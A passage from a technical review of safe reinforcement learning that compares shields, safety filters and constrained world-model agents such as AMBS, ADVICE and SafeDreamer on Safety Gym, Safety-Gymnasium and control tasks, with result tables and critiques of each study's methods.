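The explanation is plausible because DreamerV3 trains the agent's policy on sampled futures in which the shield doesn't intervene. In those futures, the robot can drive through the hazard, reach the goal and collect the reward, so the policy keeps preferring a route that the shield will block in the real environment. The standard argument that a learning algorithm still converges behind a shield doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the agent learns from what happens with the shield on.

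The backup policy doesn't solve the problem either, because it ignores reward and so isn't trained to steer the robot around the hazard towards the goal.

### Three ways to penalize unsafe actions

Goodall and Belardinelli kept the shield and added a penalty to the agent's training. The standard update for the policy follows the gradient

∇J = E[ Σ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy chooses action aₜ in state sₜ, and Gₜ is the discounted reward that follows. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make the action more likely. The more reward follows an action, the more the update raises its probability. Each of the three methods replaces Gₜ with a different expression.

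**PENL**, the penalty critic, uses

Gₜ − α · Cₜ

where Cₜ is the discounted cost that follows the action and α is a fixed weight, set to 1. The penalty critic is a network that estimates the cost beyond the end of the sampled future. This is the same kind of penalty as in a Lagrangian method, except that the weight doesn't change during training.

**PLPG**, the probabilistic logic policy gradient, adapts an earlier shielding method. It uses

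wₜ · Gₜ − α · Cₜ

with α set to 0.8. The factor wₜ is the probability that the backup policy can keep the robot safe after this action, divided by the same probability before the action. If an action reduces the backup policy's chance of staying safe from 90% to 9%, then wₜ is 0.1, and the reward that follows counts for only a tenth of its value. In practice, the program estimates wₜ from the backup policy's expected costs.

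**COPT**, counter-example guided policy optimization, uses

(1 − Wₜ) · Gₜ − α · Cₜ

with α set to 1. Wₜ increases smoothly towards 1 as the predicted cost of the sampled future rises. The aim is to ignore the reward in futures that break the safety rule, but the published settings do this only gradually. The reward counts for about 70% of its value in a future without violations, about 50% in one with a single violating step, and about 2% in one with five.

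For example, suppose a shortcut brings a reward of 12 and one violation, with a cost of 10. PENL gives the shortcut a value of 12 − 10 = 2, so an update based on this future alone would still make the shortcut more likely. COPT gives it a value of about −4. If wₜ is 0.1, PLPG gives it 1.2 − 8 = −6.8. The example omits the program's rescaling of rewards and costs, but it shows how PENL can encourage an unsafe action if the reward is large enough.

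### Violations and return

Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent with five random seeds. The table shows the return at the end of training, with its 95% confidence interval, and the violations over all of training.

| Environment | Measure | AMBS + PENL | AMBS + PLPG | AMBS + COPT | Lagrangian DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Return | 17.3 ± 3.3 | 17.8 ± 2.2 | 18.2 ± 1.7 | 19.2 ± 0.9 |
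| PointGoal1 | Total violations | 9,354 | 13,937 | 10,766 | 24,996 |
| PointGoal1 | Violations per 1,000 frames | 9.4 | 13.9 | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| PointGoal2 | Return | 10.6 ± 2.6 | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 9.2 ± 4.1 | 15.8 ± 1.8 |
| PointGoal2 | Total violations | 29,720 | 30,673 | 30,839 | 52,157 |
| PointGoal2 | Violations per 1,000 frames | 19.8 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 34.8 |
| CarGoal1 | Return | 8.9 ± 3.0 | 5.9 ± 2.3 | 6.0 ± 4.2 | 11.2 ± 4.1 |
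| CarGoal1 | Total violations | 11,423 | 13,236 | 14,500 | 28,639 |
| CarGoal1 | Violations per 1,000 frames | 11.4 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 28.6 |

Compared with the Lagrangian agent, AMBS with PENL had 63% fewer violations in PointGoal1, 43% fewer in PointGoal2 and 60% fewer in CarGoal1. Its return was 10%, 33% and 21% lower, respectively. The difference in violations is well outside the confidence intervals in all three environments. The difference in return is clear only in PointGoal2, and longer training might remove it, because the AMBS agents were still improving there when training stopped.

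A robot that reaches fewer goals probably also crosses fewer hazards, so some of the safety may come from doing less of the task. Dividing total violations by final return roughly corrects for this and leaves PENL with an advantage of 59% in PointGoal1 and 50% in CarGoal1, but only about 15% in PointGoal2. The true figures may be smaller, because the AMBS agents learned more slowly and their average return during training was probably even further behind than their final return.

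As on Atari, the shield's target was at most a 10% risk of a violation within the next 30 steps. With PENL, violations averaged 0.28 per 30 frames in PointGoal1 and 0.59 in PointGoal2. These averages fit the target only if violations came in clusters of about three in PointGoal1 and six in PointGoal2. Such clusters are plausible, because a robot that enters a hazard usually needs several steps to leave it, but the published totals don't show how long each visit lasted.

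The 2024 paper extends the AMBS guarantee to continuous states, where the condition on the model is very hard to meet. The condition limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to ε² / (2n²) in every state. With a margin ε of 0.09 and a horizon n of 30 steps, the limit is 0.0000045. If a robot's next position varies randomly around an average with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the model has this variation exactly right, its prediction of the average can be off by at most 0.03 mm. Goodall and Belardinelli did not measure whether their world model was this accurate, so the violation counts are better evidence about the shield than the theorem.

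### The Lagrangian agent's cost limit

A loose limit can let a constrained agent violate the rule often, but it does not explain the Lagrangian agent's average of 25 violations per 1,000 frames in PointGoal1. Goodall and Belardinelli set a much stricter limit than the usual one in Safety Gym, a cost of 25 per episode, so the matching numbers are a coincidence.

The appendices give the limit as 1, with a cost of 1 for each violating step. It applies to the discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.997, a violation about 230 steps ahead counts half as much as an immediate one. If an agent breaks the rule at a steady rate of r violations per step, its discounted cost is

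r / (1 − 0.997) ≈ 333 · r

so a limit of 1 allows about three violations per 1,000 steps. Over the whole of training, the Lagrangian agent's violation rate was between 8 and 12 times as high.

So the agent broke the rule this often because it had not yet learned to meet its limit. One likely reason is that its Lagrangian weight begins at 0.01, whereas PENL has a weight of 1 from the first update. PENL also assigns a cost of 10 to each violation instead of 1. Before any rescaling, a violation at the start of training therefore influences the AMBS agent's policy a thousand times as much as the Lagrangian agent's.

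Other researchers have built stronger constrained agents on world models. *SafeDreamer* (Huang et al.), for example, combined a Lagrangian method with planning inside the model and reached nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

### The shield or the penalty?

The difference in penalties makes it hard to tell how much the shield contributed. Results for plain DreamerV3, which has neither a shield nor a penalty, give a partial answer. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) list these results in their lecture slides, *Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which include the 2024 experiments despite the 2023 date.

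| Environment | Measure | Plain DreamerV3 | Lagrangian DreamerV3 | AMBS + PENL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Return | 21.9 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| PointGoal1 | Violations per 1,000 frames | 66.1 | 25.0 | 9.4 |
| PointGoal2 | Return | 21.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| PointGoal2 | Violations per 1,000 frames | 195.1 | 34.8 | 19.8 |
| CarGoal1 | Return | 17.4 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| CarGoal1 | Violations per 1,000 frames | 87.9 | 28.6 | 11.4 |

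AMBS with PENL reduced violations by 86% to 90% compared with plain DreamerV3. The Lagrangian penalty without a shield achieved 72% of that reduction in PointGoal1, 91% in PointGoal2 and 77% in CarGoal1. The rest could be due to the shield or to PENL's heavier penalty at the start of training.

Testing an agent with PENL's fixed penalty but no shield would show which explanation is right. If it committed about as many violations as AMBS with PENL, the shield would be adding little. Goodall and Belardinelli did not run this experiment. They did run the shield without a penalty, and its unstable returns show that the shield needs the penalty, but not how much the shield adds to it.

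In Safety Gym, AMBS with PENL earned 21% less than plain DreamerV3 in PointGoal1 and about half as much in the other two environments. Slower learning may explain part of the loss, but the gap still supports the suggestion that AMBS kept its high scores on Atari because playing safely and scoring well largely coincided there.

### Ten million frames

Goodall and Belardinelli also trained the agents on PointGoal1 for ten million frames, ten times as long as before. Subtracting the shorter experiment's totals from the longer one's gives an estimate of the violation rate over the last nine million frames, assuming that the first million frames were similar in both.

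| Method | Return | Total violations | Violations per 1,000 frames, first million | Violations per 1,000 frames, last nine million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBS + PENL | 16.6 ± 2.2 | 19,039 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| AMBS + PLPG | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 17,049 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| AMBS + COPT | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 18,320 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Lagrangian DreamerV3 | 19.7 ± 1.4 | 46,153 | 25.0 | 2.4 |

All four agents became much safer. Late in training, the Lagrangian agent committed 2.4 violations per 1,000 steps, below its limit of three, so constrained training did eventually work as intended. More than half of the agent's violations occurred in the first tenth of training.

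PLPG had the best overall result. It had 63% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent, and its return was 1% lower, a difference well within the margin of error. About 82% of its violations occurred in the first million frames, when the world model, the backup policy and the agent's own policy were all still learning. The late violation rates are rough estimates, and given the confidence intervals of the totals, PLPG's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6.

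PENL had the fewest violations after one million frames but the most of the three AMBS variants after ten million. Goodall and Belardinelli report that it appeared to diverge in the longer run, whereas PLPG and COPT remained more stable. The final returns fell only modestly, from 17.3 to 16.6, and the confidence intervals overlap. The instability may arise because PENL still lets a large reward outweigh the penalty for a violation, which could restart the conflict over control. Goodall and Belardinelli don't establish the cause and stress that the convergence of PLPG and COPT also needs more study.

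They suggest that AMBS may eventually earn as much return as the Lagrangian agent in other environments too. The PointGoal1 results support this for PLPG and COPT, but AMBS also had the smallest gap in return to close there. They did not run PointGoal2 or CarGoal1 for ten million frames, so it is unclear whether more training would close the larger gaps in those environments.

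## Safety-Gymnasium: newer shields, safety filters and constrained agents

Researchers at Peking University built *Safety-Gymnasium* to succeed Safety Gym, whose software link to the MuJoCo physics simulator lost support after 2021. The new suite runs on MuJoCo directly and renders images about twice as fast on an ordinary processor. It adds a racing car and a four-legged "ant" to the three older robots and includes more realistic scenes for agents that learn from camera images. In the new circle task, the robot earns reward for driving quickly around a circle and incurs a cost if it crosses a wall. Other new tasks reward speed but set a speed limit, or divide one robot's joints among several agents.

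The suite comes with SafePO, a library of 16 safe reinforcement learning algorithms that its developers tested in 54 environments. Researchers testing a shield on the suite can therefore compare it with constrained agents from the library.

Results from the two suites are not strictly comparable, even on tasks with the same name, because the builders adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them from shaking. Users can define a new environment in about 100 lines of code. The studies of shields and filters described here all changed the standard tasks, so their violation counts can't be compared directly with each other.

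### ADVICE: classifying actions without a dynamics model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) introduces a shield called ADVICE. ADVICE compares the current state and the proposed action with state-action pairs from earlier episodes, and never predicts where the action leads.

1. Let the agent train without a shield for 1,000 episodes.
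2. Label a pair as unsafe if it led directly to a crash. Label it as safe if it was the first of its episode or completed the task. Leave out all other pairs.
3. Train a neural network to compress each pair into a short vector, so that pairs with the same label lie close together and pairs with different labels lie far apart.
4. From then on, compress each proposed action together with its state, and find the five nearest labelled pairs. Allow the action if at least four of them are safe.
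5. Otherwise, test a grid of alternative actions and play the one with the highest estimated value among those that pass. If none passes, play the original action.

After each episode, ADVICE can set the required number of safe neighbours anywhere from three to five. The choice depends on how the crash rate in the last three episodes compares with the rate in the last 25. Bethell and colleagues want an agent that has been safe for a while to get more freedom, but with their settings, the formula relaxes the shield only if more than half of the last 25 episodes ended in a crash and the latest three went much better. If an agent rarely crashes, its shield can therefore become stricter but not more lenient.

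The ADVICE experiments used the Car robot, with five runs per method. In four of the five tasks, a collision ends the episode, so an agent commits at most one violation per episode. The baselines were DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions; two Lagrangian methods, one of them reward-constrained policy optimization (RCPO); a safety critic that deliberately overestimates danger; and a shield that looks up past mistakes in a table.

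ADVICE had about 50% fewer violations than the other methods, but the main plots start at episode 1,000, when the shield switches on. If an unshielded agent crashed at a constant rate, halving that rate for the last 1,000 of 2,000 episodes would reduce its total crashes by 25%. The reduction would be even smaller for an agent that learns to crash less often on its own. However, Bethell and colleagues write that ADVICE ended up with fewer violations than the Lagrangian version of DDPG, whose constraint applied from the first episode.

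The unshielded phase can last up to a million time steps, which is the length of the AMBS agents' entire training in PointGoal1. ADVICE is still quick compared with an earlier shield based on learned automata, which needed about 10,000 episodes before it began to help. A shield trained in a similar environment can replace the unshielded phase. Bethell and colleagues trained one on random layouts and moved it to a task with a fixed wall of obstacles, where it reduced violations by more than 50% over 1,000 episodes.

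In the task with the wall, most of the other agents squeezed through a gap to reach the goal, whereas ADVICE went around. Its reward was lower, partly because the reward function penalizes every movement away from the goal. On random layouts, its return came very close to that of the other methods once Bethell and colleagues doubled the maximum episode length.

The table of past mistakes never blocked an action because each observation has about 32 distance readings, and the agent never saw the same combination twice, even after rounding. ADVICE can block actions in new states because its network compares states by similarity instead of requiring an exact match.

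ADVICE's advantage probably depends on how rare the safety signal is. In the four tasks that end on collision, the Lagrangian agents received a cost only at the moment of the crash, which gave them little to learn from. In the fifth task, hazards add a cost at every step and don't end the episode. Bethell and colleagues report in their main text that ADVICE had the lowest average cost on this task, but in the appendix they describe it as "on par with cost-based approaches".

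### An adaptive shield with a learned dynamics model

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a shield that does use a learned dynamics model. In their experiments, gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping change from one episode to the next, and the shield has to infer the change from the robot's movements. The model predicts the next state as

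ŝ = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + bₖ · gₖ(s, a)

where each g is a neural network and each b is a number. Kwon and colleagues trained the networks beforehand on 1,000 episodes from an ordinary PPO agent, and then kept them fixed. During an episode, the program only fits the few numbers b to the transitions it has just observed. This means solving a small system of linear equations, so the model can adapt without retraining.

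The shield does not intervene while the robot is far from every hazard. When the robot comes close, the shield samples several actions from the agent's policy and predicts the next state for each. It then subtracts a safety margin from the predicted distance to the nearest hazard. The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the size of recent errors to find a bound that new errors should rarely exceed, here 2% of the time. The shield picks at random from the highest-scoring safe actions. If it finds no safe action, it takes the highest-scoring one.

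Kwon and colleagues proved that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the 2% error rate and ε is the share of steps at which no safe action is available. The proof assumes that the margin really does cover 98% of errors. Even if a safe action is always available, the bound allows violations in 2% of steps. In five of the eight combinations of robot and task, plain RCPO without a shield already stayed below 2%, so the guarantee adds little there.

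The Point and Car robots were trained on four tasks for two million steps, with three seeds. The agents had a cost limit of zero, and the constrained agents used for comparison received the true physical parameters. The new method combines the shield with a training penalty that steers the policy away from actions with a high expected cost. The table compares results for the Point robot with and without the shield, using the same penalty weight. The shield chooses among ten sampled actions. The cost rate is the share of steps with a violation.

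| Task | Measure | RCPO | RCPO + penalty | RCPO + penalty + shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Return | 16.35 | 15.93 | 16.40 |
| Goal | Cost rate | 2.50% | 2.37% | 2.29% |
| Button | Return | 8.97 | 9.05 | 8.22 |
| Button | Cost rate | 1.69% | 1.77% | 1.98% |
| Push | Return | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Push | Cost rate | 0.63% | 0.82% | 0.65% |
| Circle | Return | 30.78 | 24.97 | 29.97 |
| Circle | Cost rate | 2.47% | 1.55% | 2.16% |

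Adding the shield to the penalty lowered the cost rate in two tasks and raised it in the other two. Kwon and colleagues also tried 5, 20 and 50 sampled actions. Across all four settings, the cost rate was lower with the shield than with the penalty alone in nine of 16 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. With the Car robot and ten sampled actions, the full method had a lower cost rate than RCPO in the goal and circle tasks but a higher one in the button and push tasks.

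The results were better in some cases when the starting point was PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. In the circle task, the Car robot's cost rate fell from 2.57% to 1.74% with the new penalty, and to 1.01% when the shield was added. The Point robot's cost rate in the same task fell from 13.38% to 2.15% with the new penalty alone, but was slightly higher, at 2.42%, with the shield added.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the full method gives the best balance of return and safety, including under physical conditions outside the training range. Their plots for those conditions support this more clearly than the table does. They attribute the irregular effect of the number of sampled actions to random sampling and to errors in the dynamics model. If the model ranks the actions wrongly, sampling more of them doesn't help. The short horizon may be another reason, because the shield usually looks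 only one or two steps ahead and a moving robot may need longer to stop.

They also replaced their dynamics model with a transformer, a common type of neural network for sequences. The transformer predicted the next state less accurately, and the shielded agent earned less reward and committed more violations. A better dynamics model therefore seems to make this shield more effective, though the shield's overall contribution is hard to separate from that of the penalty.

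Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rely much less on learning. In their framework, experts design the shield using a theorem prover, and the program infers only the unknown parameters at runtime. This gives a probabilistic guarantee for the whole system, but it requires someone who can write down the dynamics.

### When a filter costs no return

A safety filter does the same job as a shield, but it works directly on continuous states instead of a finite abstraction. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfect filter doesn't lower the return an agent can eventually reach, compared with the best policy that never breaks the rule. Researchers often assume that restricting an agent, as all these shields do, lowers that return.

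They require the probability of ever reaching a failure state to be zero. They consider the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever, the continuous counterpart of the winning region in a shield game. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem requires four assumptions.

- This safe set isn't empty, and every episode starts inside it.
- The dynamics and the reward function don't change over time.
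- Rewards are bounded.
- The filter is perfect and doesn't change over time. It replaces every action that could take the agent out of the safe set, and it leaves every other action alone.

Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves the safe set, whichever learning algorithm it uses. As with a fixed shield, an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the filter on. The best policy it can find, with the filter still on, gets the same reward as the best policy that never breaks the rule.

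The equality holds because a perfect filter doesn't change a policy that never breaks the rule, so the agent behind the filter can do at least as well as any safe policy. Any policy combined with the filter is also a safe policy, so the agent can't do better than the best of them. This is true even if the agent doesn't know the filter exists.

This is consistent with the proof by Heck and colleagues that, for risk limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can both respect the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged in every MDP. With a limit of zero, the agent has no risk to divide between situations, so the filter can judge each action separately. The filter's theorem therefore doesn't extend to shields that tolerate a small risk, such as AMBS.

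The theorem also describes the agent at the end of training. It does not limit how long the agent needs to learn, and the filter could make learning slower or faster. If breaking the rule brings high reward, an unrestricted agent can still get more reward than the best safe policy.

### Where a learned model breaks the assumptions

A filter built from a learned model usually makes some errors, either blocking safe actions or permitting unsafe ones. If it wrongly blocks a narrow gap on the fastest safe route, the agent converges to the best remaining route, and further training will not recover the lost return. If it wrongly permits an unsafe shortcut, the agent will tend to take it, as it would with a shield built from point estimates.

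The convergence result also assumes that the filter is fixed, which isn't true of shields that improve during training. ADVICE changes the number of safe neighbours it requires, and AMBS keeps updating its world model and backup policy. The theorem requires a perfect filter throughout, but ADVICE has no filter during its first 1,000 episodes.

If a learned model gives a crash some tiny probability after every action, requiring zero risk also leaves the safe set empty. A designer then has to ignore probabilities below some threshold or accept a small risk, and either choice gives up the absolute guarantee. A single filter can serve any number of agents and tasks, but only as long as the dynamics and the failure states stay the same. In the experiments of Kwon and colleagues, each episode would need a new filter, or a single filter would have to be cautious enough for every combination of gravity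 and friction.

### Testing two imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested two filters with the Car robot. In the goal task, the robot drives to a fixed goal among four fixed pillars inside a square wall. In the circle task, it drives around a circle inside a wall. Hitting a pillar or crossing a wall is a violation and ends the episode.

The backup policy and safety value function for both filters were trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator. The value function estimates whether the backup policy can still keep the robot safe. The value-based filter relies on this estimate alone, so it doesn't predict individual future states. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action, followed by the backup policy for a fixed number of steps. It accepts the action only if the robot reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

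A stationary car among fixed obstacles stays safe, so a short simulation showing that the car can stop in time is enough to guarantee safety indefinitely. The guarantee holds only if obstacles can't move into the car and the simulation models the car correctly. RECREG performs a similar check in a learned world model, which may wrongly predict that the car will stop in time.

Oh and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that reuses past experience, to train agents with each filter. They compared these agents with agents trained by CPO and by SAC without a filter. They ran each method with five seeds, for 100,000 training steps in the goal task and 150,000 in the circle task, and published the results as curves.

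| Method | Violations, goal | Final return, goal | Violations, circle | Final return, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC + rollout-based filter | 0 | About the same as SAC | 0 | Highest |
| SAC + value-based filter | Some, fewer than SAC or CPO | About the same as SAC | Some, fewer than SAC or CPO | About the same as SAC |
| SAC without a filter | Second most | Similar to the filtered agents | Most | Below the rollout-based filter |
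| CPO | Most | Much lower | Second most | Very low |

The rollout-based filter prevented every violation in both tasks without reducing its agents' return. The value-based filter allowed some violations because it relies entirely on a learned estimate. These counts cover only the training of the driving policy. They exclude any simulator crashes that occurred earlier, when Oh and colleagues trained the filters.

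In the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster and ended with a higher return than the unfiltered agent. This advantage doesn't follow from the theorem, since an unfiltered agent could in principle learn the same policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removed many useless attempts. Driving fast around the circle often ends at the wall, so an unfiltered agent spends much of its training on episodes that stop early. In the goal task, the direct route is often free of obstacles, and the filter made less difference to learning speed.

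CPO's low return mostly reflects slow learning. When Oh and colleagues let it train until it converged, it matched the other methods in the goal task. In the circle task, its return was about the same as unfiltered SAC's but stayed below that of the agent with the rollout-based filter. SAC can learn from the same experience many times, whereas CPO needs new data for each update, so a short training run favours SAC with or without a filter. A Lagrangian version of SAC would have been a closer comparison, but Oh and colleagues didn't include one.

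### SafeDreamer: planning under a cost limit

Constrained agents can also use a learned model. SafeDreamer, by Huang et al., plans in a neural world model similar to the one behind AMBS. Two of its three versions replan before every action.

1. Sample many sequences of actions, some at random and some from a policy trained for reward.
2. Predict the reward and cost of each sequence in the world model.
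3. If too few sequences stay below the cost limit, prefer those with the lowest cost. Otherwise, discard the sequences above the limit and prefer those with the highest reward.
4. Use the best sequences to decide where to sample next, and repeat this several times.
5. Play the first action of the final plan, and start again at the next step.

The second planning version also subtracts a weighted cost from the reward when it ranks the safe sequences. A Lagrangian update sets the weight according to the costs the agent has incurred. The subtracted cost includes a network's estimate of costs after the plan ends, which helps the agent avoid later dangers.

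Planning of this kind comes close to shielding, since the agent checks predicted violations before it acts. To compare a short plan with a limit for a whole episode, SafeDreamer scales up the predicted cost:

C′ = (C / H) · L

Here C is the predicted cost of the plan, H is its length and L is the length of an episode. Suppose a plan covers 15 steps, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is 25. Ignoring discounting, the planner accepts the plan only if C is below 0.375. It therefore rejects a plan with even one certain violation, although the limit allows 25 per episode. Unlike a shield, the planner searches for a new action at every step instead of checking one that the agent proposes.

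Planning while the robot is moving takes time, so the third version instead trains a policy on 15-step futures predicted by the world model, with a Lagrangian penalty. At runtime, it relies on what the policy has learned and has no check on the policy's actions.

SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium tasks whether it received camera images or numerical sensor readings. Huang et al. wrote that when the cost limit was close to zero, earlier Lagrangian methods often exceeded it or no longer completed the task. Kwon et al. set the limit to exactly zero, and most of their agents' cost rates were still between 0.5% and 3%. Those agents also had to cope with changing physics, so the two results don't show how much of the difference comes from SafeDreamer's world model.

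*VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies a constrained world-model agent to driving. It trains DreamerV3 on recorded data, such as bird's-eye images of traffic, and then trains a policy on predicted futures that include safety estimates. Because training uses only recorded data, the agent causes no new violations while it learns, but it can't discover the model's errors by trying actions in the environment.

None of the three shield and filter studies compared its method with SafeDreamer. Bethell and colleagues compared theirs with Lagrangian methods that had no world model, Kwon and colleagues with six safe learning algorithms that also had none, and Oh and colleagues with only CPO and plain SAC. The closest comparison is between AMBS and the Lagrangian version of DreamerV3 in the older suite. This version of DreamerV3 resembles SafeDreamer's third version, which trains its policy in the world model but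 doesn't plan at runtime. The SafeDreamer versions that plan before each action would be a harder test for a shield, because they too can reject a dangerous action before the robot carries it out.

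## Control tasks: pendulums, quadrotors and other continuous systems

A pendulum's state is just two numbers, its angle and its speed of rotation, but each can take infinitely many values. The shields for gridworlds need a finite list of states, so they can't handle a pendulum directly. To get around this, control researchers mainly divide the state space into a finite number of cells, fit a linear equation or another simple formula that a program can analyse exactly, or fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error bar for each prediction.

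All of these methods work best with few state variables. A pendulum has two, a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane has six, and the simulated one-legged robot Hopper has eleven.

### Dividing the state space into cells

Dividing a continuous system's state space into cells turns it into a large gridworld. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) builds shields this way for systems that combine smooth motion with sudden changes, such as a bouncing ball.

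1. Divide the state space into a grid of cells.
2. For each cell and action, pick points spread across the cell and simulate the action from each of them.
3. List every cell in which a simulated point lands as a possible outcome of the action.
4. Work backwards from the unsafe cells, as in the original shield game.

The simulations use the true dynamics, so this shield needs a simulator but has no errors from a learned model. It can still miss a danger if a state between two sampled points leads to a cell that none of the samples reached.

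Brorholt and colleagues also found that agents trained with the shield did better than agents that received it only after training. An agent trained without a shield may learn a fast route that depends on risky actions. A shield added later blocks those actions when the agent can no longer learn another route.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 cells per variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 cells, the quadrotor a trillion and Hopper 10²². Storing the permitted actions for every cell also takes a lot of memory. The tool *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) uses less by compressing the shield into a decision tree, which works because neighbouring cells often have the same permitted actions. However, it still has to solve the game for all the cells before compressing the shield.

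The choice of coordinates also affects whether a grid can produce a working shield. Suppose a satellite circles a planet at a constant distance. After one step, the states in a square cell spread over several other cells, some of which extend farther from the planet. The opponent in the shield game can pick the outermost cell each time, so the satellite spirals outwards in the model but not in reality. Smaller cells slow this drift but don't stop it. If the grid uses distance and angle instead, each step changes only the angle, and the drift disappears. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) shows that a shield's guarantees carry over from transformed coordinates to the original system, and that a simple grid can work in the transformed coordinates even when no grid works in the original ones.

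### Estimating the safe region from data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, also use a grid, but they estimate the safe region from recorded transitions. This region is a controlled invariant set, meaning that the agent always has an action that will probably keep it inside. They model the system as a linear MDP, in which every transition probability is a weighted sum of features, which are functions of the state and action. The designer supplies the features, and the method estimates only the weights.

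For a shield that looks one step ahead, the method works as follows.

1. Start with all grid points that obey the safety rule.
2. For each point and action, estimate the probability that the next state is still in the region, and subtract a margin that is larger where there is less data.
3. Remove every point at which no action reaches the required probability.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no more points drop out.
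5. Collect fresh data and repeat the test once on the finished region. Use the region as a shield only if all of its points pass.

The fifth step is necessary because the search keeps points whose estimates look good, and some of them look good only by luck.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, in which a car has to swing back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. The car breaks the rule if it leaves a permitted range of positions and speeds. The grid has 6,000 points, and the model has 108 features. They trained agents with DQN and with SARSA, an older algorithm that also learns the value of each action, using 30 seeds for each combination.

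| Algorithm | Shield | Runs without a violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Off | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN | On | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | Off | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA | On | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The improvement in safety is far too large to be due to chance. The differences in reaching the goal could be due to chance, although Hashimoto and colleagues give a plausible reason for the drop with SARSA. The car needs to move aggressively to gain speed, and the shield restricts such moves near the edge of the safe region.

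The theoretical guarantee doesn't explain the 30 safe runs. The proof subtracts a correction for rounding each state to the nearest grid point. With the published features and grid, this correction is more than 10, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the shield in the experiment can't have applied the full correction. MountainCar also has no randomness, so the probability that an action leads to a given region is either 0 or 1, and a sum of smooth features can only approximate the jump between them.

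All 30 runs were safe, which is still good evidence for this small task. It means the true share of safe runs is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the designer can supply a small safe region and its safe actions at the start. They did not test a constrained agent.

### Linear models and formulas

A program that works with formulas can check a whole range of states at once, without cells or samples. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig use a linear model for this purpose in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022):

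x′ = A · x + B · u + c + Δ

Here x is the current state, u is the action and x′ is the next state. A, B and c describe the model. The error Δ is unknown, but each of its components lies between −ε and ε.

If the safety rule is also linear, the shield can substitute this formula into the rule and use the worst error within the bounds. This gives the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on the current state and action that guarantees a safe next state for every error within the bounds.

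Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig illustrate this with a car that has to reach the end of a road quickly without breaking a speed limit. Suppose the limit is 10 m/s, each unit of throttle adds 0.5 m/s, and the model's prediction can be off by 0.1 m/s. If v is the current speed, the condition is

v + 0.5 · u + 0.1 ≤ 10

At 9.5 m/s, the car may use up to 0.8 units of throttle. The condition has to allow for an error of 0.2 m/s over two steps and 1 m/s over ten. In an unstable system, such as a pendulum balanced upright, each step also amplifies the errors of earlier steps, so the safety margin grows even faster with the horizon.

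The guarantee depends on ε, the bound on the model's error. A linear model fits a nonlinear system well only near the states in the data, and elsewhere the error can be larger than any measured so far. If ε is too small, the shield can approve an unsafe action, but an ε large enough to cover the error across the whole state space may make the shield block most useful actions. Fitting separate linear models to different regions can reduce the error, but each region then needs its own data.

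Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, allow more general formulas. Their method, VELM, learns the dynamics as symbolic expressions. It then uses reachability analysis to compute a region containing every state the system could reach, rather than following individual trajectories. The shield confines the agent to states from which, according to this analysis, it cannot break the rule. Wang and Zhu report that VELM significantly reduced violations in a range of environments.

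Reachability analysis covers every behaviour of the learned formula, including rare ones that sampling would probably miss. But if the true system has speed-dependent friction that the formula omits, the analysis can certify an unsafe action as safe.

### A Gaussian process that checks whether the agent can recover

A Gaussian process predicts the outcome of an action from similar recorded transitions, and its error bars are wider where there are few such transitions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses these error bars in a shield that decides at every step whether the agent or a backup controller acts.

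1. Take the measured state, with the known sensor noise as its initial uncertainty.
2. Predict the state after the agent's proposed action.
3. Predict the following steps on the assumption that the backup controller takes over. The default horizon is 20 steps.
4. Draw an ellipsoid around each predicted state, extending 3.82 standard deviations from its centre.
5. Check that every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and that the last one lies inside an invariant set, where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely.
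6. If both conditions hold, play the agent's action. Otherwise, switch to the backup controller.

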